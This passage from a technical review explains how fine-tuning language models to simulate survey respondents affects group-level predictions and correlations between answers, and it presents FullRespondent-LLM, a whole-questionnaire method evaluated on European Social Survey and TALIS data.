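Before training, the base version of Llama3-8B gave nearly the same prediction for every country, while the Instruct version's predictions varied more. Forward KL training slightly increased the variation in the base model and reduced it in the Instruct model, until the two were about equal. Cao and colleagues take this convergence as a sign that training makes models more sensitive to national differences. Their test with randomly swapped country names, described earlier, supports this even for the Instruct model, whose predictions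 became more alike. On new questions, naming the right country instead of a random one raised the Instruct model's similarity score by an average of only 0.011 before training and 0.024 afterwards. For the base model, the average gain rose from 0.002 to 0.016. Much of the Instruct model's original variation was therefore unrelated to real differences between countries, and training removed more of that than of the useful variation.

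Within one country, Suh and colleagues found that after training, but not before, predictions for an education group were closest to the real answers of people with similar education (see the section on calibration). The same pattern appeared for party, ideology, and age, though training included none of the age groups.

The exception was people whose race the survey records as "Other". For this group, training closed only 27.5% of the gap to the limit set by sampling noise, compared with an average of 43% for groups missing from the training data. Suh and colleagues suspect that the category is too diverse for a model to infer its opinions from those of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian respondents.

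The pattern shows that the model puts groups in roughly the right order, but not that the differences between them are the right size. In the two-group example, the hesitant model predicts a "yes" share of 0.65 for the more favourable group, whose real share is 0.80, and 0.35 for the other group. The real share of 0.80 is 0.15 away from the first prediction and 0.45 away from the second, so the pattern looks correct even though the predicted gap between the groups is half the real gap.

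Comparing the predicted and real differences directly avoids this problem. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* made this comparison on the European Social Survey by editing one or two details in each profile, such as education or age, and checking how far the average answer moved. Training Qwen3.5-9B with cross-entropy on individual answers reduced the average error in these shifts from 0.262 to 0.169 points on a six-point scale. For the contrast between people under 30 and people over 60, the error fell from 0.399 to 0.231.

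Huang and colleagues train on such shifts explicitly in the second stage of Distribution Shift Alignment. With Llama3-8B, this lowered the average Wasserstein distance on new World Values Survey questions from 0.081 to 0.064. As with their Qwen3 results, the 0.081 figure matches one that Cao and colleagues published, so the two figures may not be directly comparable. The measure also combines errors that all countries share with errors in the differences between countries, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from predicting those differences better.

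### What single questions leave out

A model could predict every group's answers to every question perfectly and still simulate implausible people. The appendix to *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* gives a minimal example with two yes-or-no questions and two populations.

| Answers to the two questions | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 0.5 | 0 |
| Yes, no | 0 | 0.5 |
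| No, yes | 0 | 0.5 |
| No, no | 0.5 | 0 |

In populations A and B, half the people support each of two proposals, so the distributions for single questions, called the marginals, are identical. But in population A the same people support both proposals, while in population B nobody supports both. Any loss computed only from the marginals, such as cross-entropy or Wasserstein distance on one question at a time, has the same value for both populations. Drawing each answer separately from a perfect single-question model gives each of the four combinations of answers a probability of 0.25, which is wrong for both populations.

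Background details restore some of the connection. Covariance, which measures how far two answers move together, splits in the same way as variance:

covariance of two answers = average covariance within groups + covariance of the group averages

Training on single questions with the group in the prompt can get the covariance of the group averages right, because that covariance depends only on each group's marginals. The training doesn't constrain the covariance within groups, which is zero if the researcher draws each answer separately.

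Social scientists often rely on these connections. They measure an attitude with several questions and add up the answers, which makes sense only if the questions measure the same thing. Cronbach's alpha is the usual check. For r questions with answers Y₁, …, Yᵣ,

α = r/(r − 1) · (1 − Σⱼ Var(Yⱼ) / Var(Σⱼ Yⱼ))

If the answers are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the separate variances, and alpha is 0. If people who score high on one question also score high on the others, the total varies much more, and alpha approaches 1.

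If four questions about transport each have the same answer shares as the running example, and the correlation between any two is 0.6, the separate variances add up to 5.31 and the variance of the total is 14.87, so alpha is 0.86. If a model predicts the whole group's shares exactly but each answer is drawn separately, alpha is 0. If the model also distinguishes drivers from non-drivers, whose shares on all four questions match the earlier example, the difference between the groups raises alpha to 0.56.

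Real backgrounds usually help less than that. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė fitted a regression to predict each employee's answers from eleven profile fields, including age, education and position. The regression was only 1.0% better than using other respondents' answer frequencies. So almost all of the covariance between answers must lie within groups, where single-question training can't capture it.

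*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an earlier audit of 37 models by the same researchers, explains why this matters for survey scales. Besides plausible answers to each question, a scale needs questions that vary together as theory predicts and a score that is reliable and relates to other measures as expected. In the later audit, 33 of 47 ordinary text-generating models reproduced the pattern of correlations between questions better than any of the 14 decision models. The text-generating models wrote all 68 answers in one go, so each answer could depend on the earlier ones, whereas the decision models returned a separate distribution for each question. The prompts and services also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of answering in one go.

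Williams and colleagues found that OpinionGPT matched people's answers to single questions better than prompting did, but matched the correlations between questions worse. They computed the correlation between every pair of questions across the average answers of ten groups, then compared the results with the real survey. The patterns correlated at 0.09 for OpinionGPT and 0.16 for prompting, compared with 0.999 between two random halves of the real respondents. Because these correlations use group averages, they test how groups differ from question to question, not how one person's answers go together. A model that predicted each group's marginals correctly would reproduce them exactly. Williams and colleagues suggest that OpinionGPT does poorly because it has separate weights for each group, which can diverge. A single model trained on all groups would not have this problem.

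### Training on whole questionnaires

A model needs a loss on the whole set of answers to learn which answers go together. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* proposes such a method, FullRespondent-LLM, which combines two fine-tuned models.

The respondent model predicts a person's answers one after another, with the earlier questions and answers in the prompt. For background x and answers y₁, …, yₘ, its loss is

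−ln P(y₁, …, yₘ | x) = −Σₛ ln P(yₛ | x, y₁, …, yₛ₋₁)

The equality is the chain rule of probability, so adding up ordinary cross-entropy losses gives the negative log likelihood of the complete questionnaire. The expected loss is therefore lowest when the predicted probability of every combination of answers is correct. In population A, the lowest possible loss for the pair of questions is ln 2, or 0.69, because the first answer determines the second. Predicting each answer separately gives a loss of at least 1.39. The researchers shuffle the order of the questions during training so the model doesn't depend on a particular order.

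This model tends to get the marginals slightly wrong. In training it predicts each answer from the person's real earlier answers, but when it generates a questionnaire it uses its own earlier answers, so mistakes can build up. The other model, trained on one question at a time with cross-entropy on individual answers, gives better marginals. The researchers average its predictions over everyone in a population cell, such as people of the same country, gender and age band, to get target shares for each question.

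The last step reconciles the two. Let P be the respondent model's distribution over complete questionnaires. The method looks for the distribution Q with the smallest KL(Q||P) among those whose marginals equal the target shares. The solution has the form

Q(y) ∝ P(y) · Πⱼ cⱼ(yⱼ)

with one factor cⱼ for each possible answer to each question. Each questionnaire therefore becomes more or less common as a whole, and no individual answer changes.

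If the respondent model generates yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes and no-no with shares of 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, the yes share is 60% on each question, while the single-question model predicts 50%. Multiplying each questionnaire's weight by 0.775 for every "yes" it contains, then rescaling the results to sum to 1, gives shares of 0.397, 0.103, 0.103 and 0.397. Both marginals are now 50%, and the two answers still agree about 80% of the time. The odds ratio, (0.5 × 0.3)/(0.1 × 0.1) = 15, does not change.

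If T is the real distribution of questionnaires and Q* is the projection using the true marginals, the remaining error splits into two parts:

KL(T||Q) = KL(T||Q*) + KL(Q*||Q)

The term KL(T||Q*) measures the respondent model's error in which answers go together, and KL(Q*||Q) measures the error from imperfect marginals. The projection cannot increase the forward KL from the real distribution when the marginals are perfect, but it can when they are poor.

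The respondent model generates 16 questionnaires for each person, and an algorithm adjusts the questionnaires' weights until the marginals fit. The method can only reweight combinations of answers that the model has generated. With one questionnaire per person, the worst marginal was still off by 0.195, compared with 0.001 when there were 16.

The researchers tested the method on 21 questions about personal values from the European Social Survey and 12 questions about teachers' confidence in their own abilities from TALIS, an international survey of teachers. They compared it with an untrained model, single-question training, and a model that receives its earlier answers but is trained in a fixed order and updated after every question. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B in countries missing from the training data. "Alpha error" is the average absolute difference between simulated and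 real values of Cronbach's alpha. "Item" is the Jensen-Shannon divergence for single questions, and "joint" is the divergence for combinations of answers to questions about the same attitude.

| Method | ESS alpha error | ESS item | ESS joint | TALIS alpha error | TALIS item | TALIS joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.625 | 0.084 | 0.175 | 0.786 | 0.069 | 0.309 |
| Single questions | 0.493 | 0.014 | 0.039 | 0.772 | 0.012 | 0.150 |
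| Fixed order | 0.089 | 0.045 | 0.049 | 0.076 | 0.015 | 0.034 |
| FullRespondent-LLM | 0.028 | 0.014 | 0.009 | 0.003 | 0.012 | 0.013 |

Single-question training brought the marginals much closer to the real ones but barely improved alpha on TALIS. FullRespondent-LLM had the same item error as single-question training because it copies the marginals from that training. It had the lowest alpha and joint errors in all 12 combinations of survey, model and test, including tests on attitudes that were missing from the training data.

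In an ablation on unseen attitudes in the European survey, the whole-questionnaire likelihood accounted for the gain in reliability. The respondent model alone had an alpha error of 0.076, against 0.363 for single-question training, and adding the projection left it almost unchanged at 0.078. The projection did lower the item error from 0.027 to 0.024 and the joint error from 0.028 to 0.022. The ablation also suggests that a model has to give up less accuracy on single questions to learn the joint distribution than the fixed-order baseline's item error of 0.044 implies.

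Learning the connections takes little data. With 1,000 training respondents instead of 28,268, the alpha error on unseen attitudes was 0.066, but the item error rose from 0.024 to 0.054. The generated questionnaires were also useful for predicting a real person's missing answer from their other answers. A simple classifier trained on them had a log loss of 1.421 on real respondents, compared with 1.411 for one trained on real questionnaires.

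On unseen attitudes, the method's error in alpha is still about ten times the average difference between two random resamples of real Europeans, which is 0.007. Results were mixed for other features of how people fill in questionnaires, such as how often they choose extreme answers or give the same answer throughout. All the figures come from one training run per model, and in a small test on pricing decisions with 97 respondents, the method could not be distinguished from the fixed-order baseline.

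The method also needs records that link each person's answers, which published tables of group shares don't provide. A researcher who has such records for the questions being studied may not need a language model. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared their models with a Gaussian copula, a standard statistical model that generates correlated answers while preserving each question's answer shares. On their combined score for realism, where 1 is perfect, a copula fitted to 163 employees scored 0.824 and the best of the 47 text-generating models scored 0.813. The copula had a slight advantage because those employees were also part of the reference sample. None of the language models had trained on the survey. A copula can't estimate answers to a question nobody has answered yet, so FullRespondent-LLM's results on unseen attitudes are most useful for such questions.
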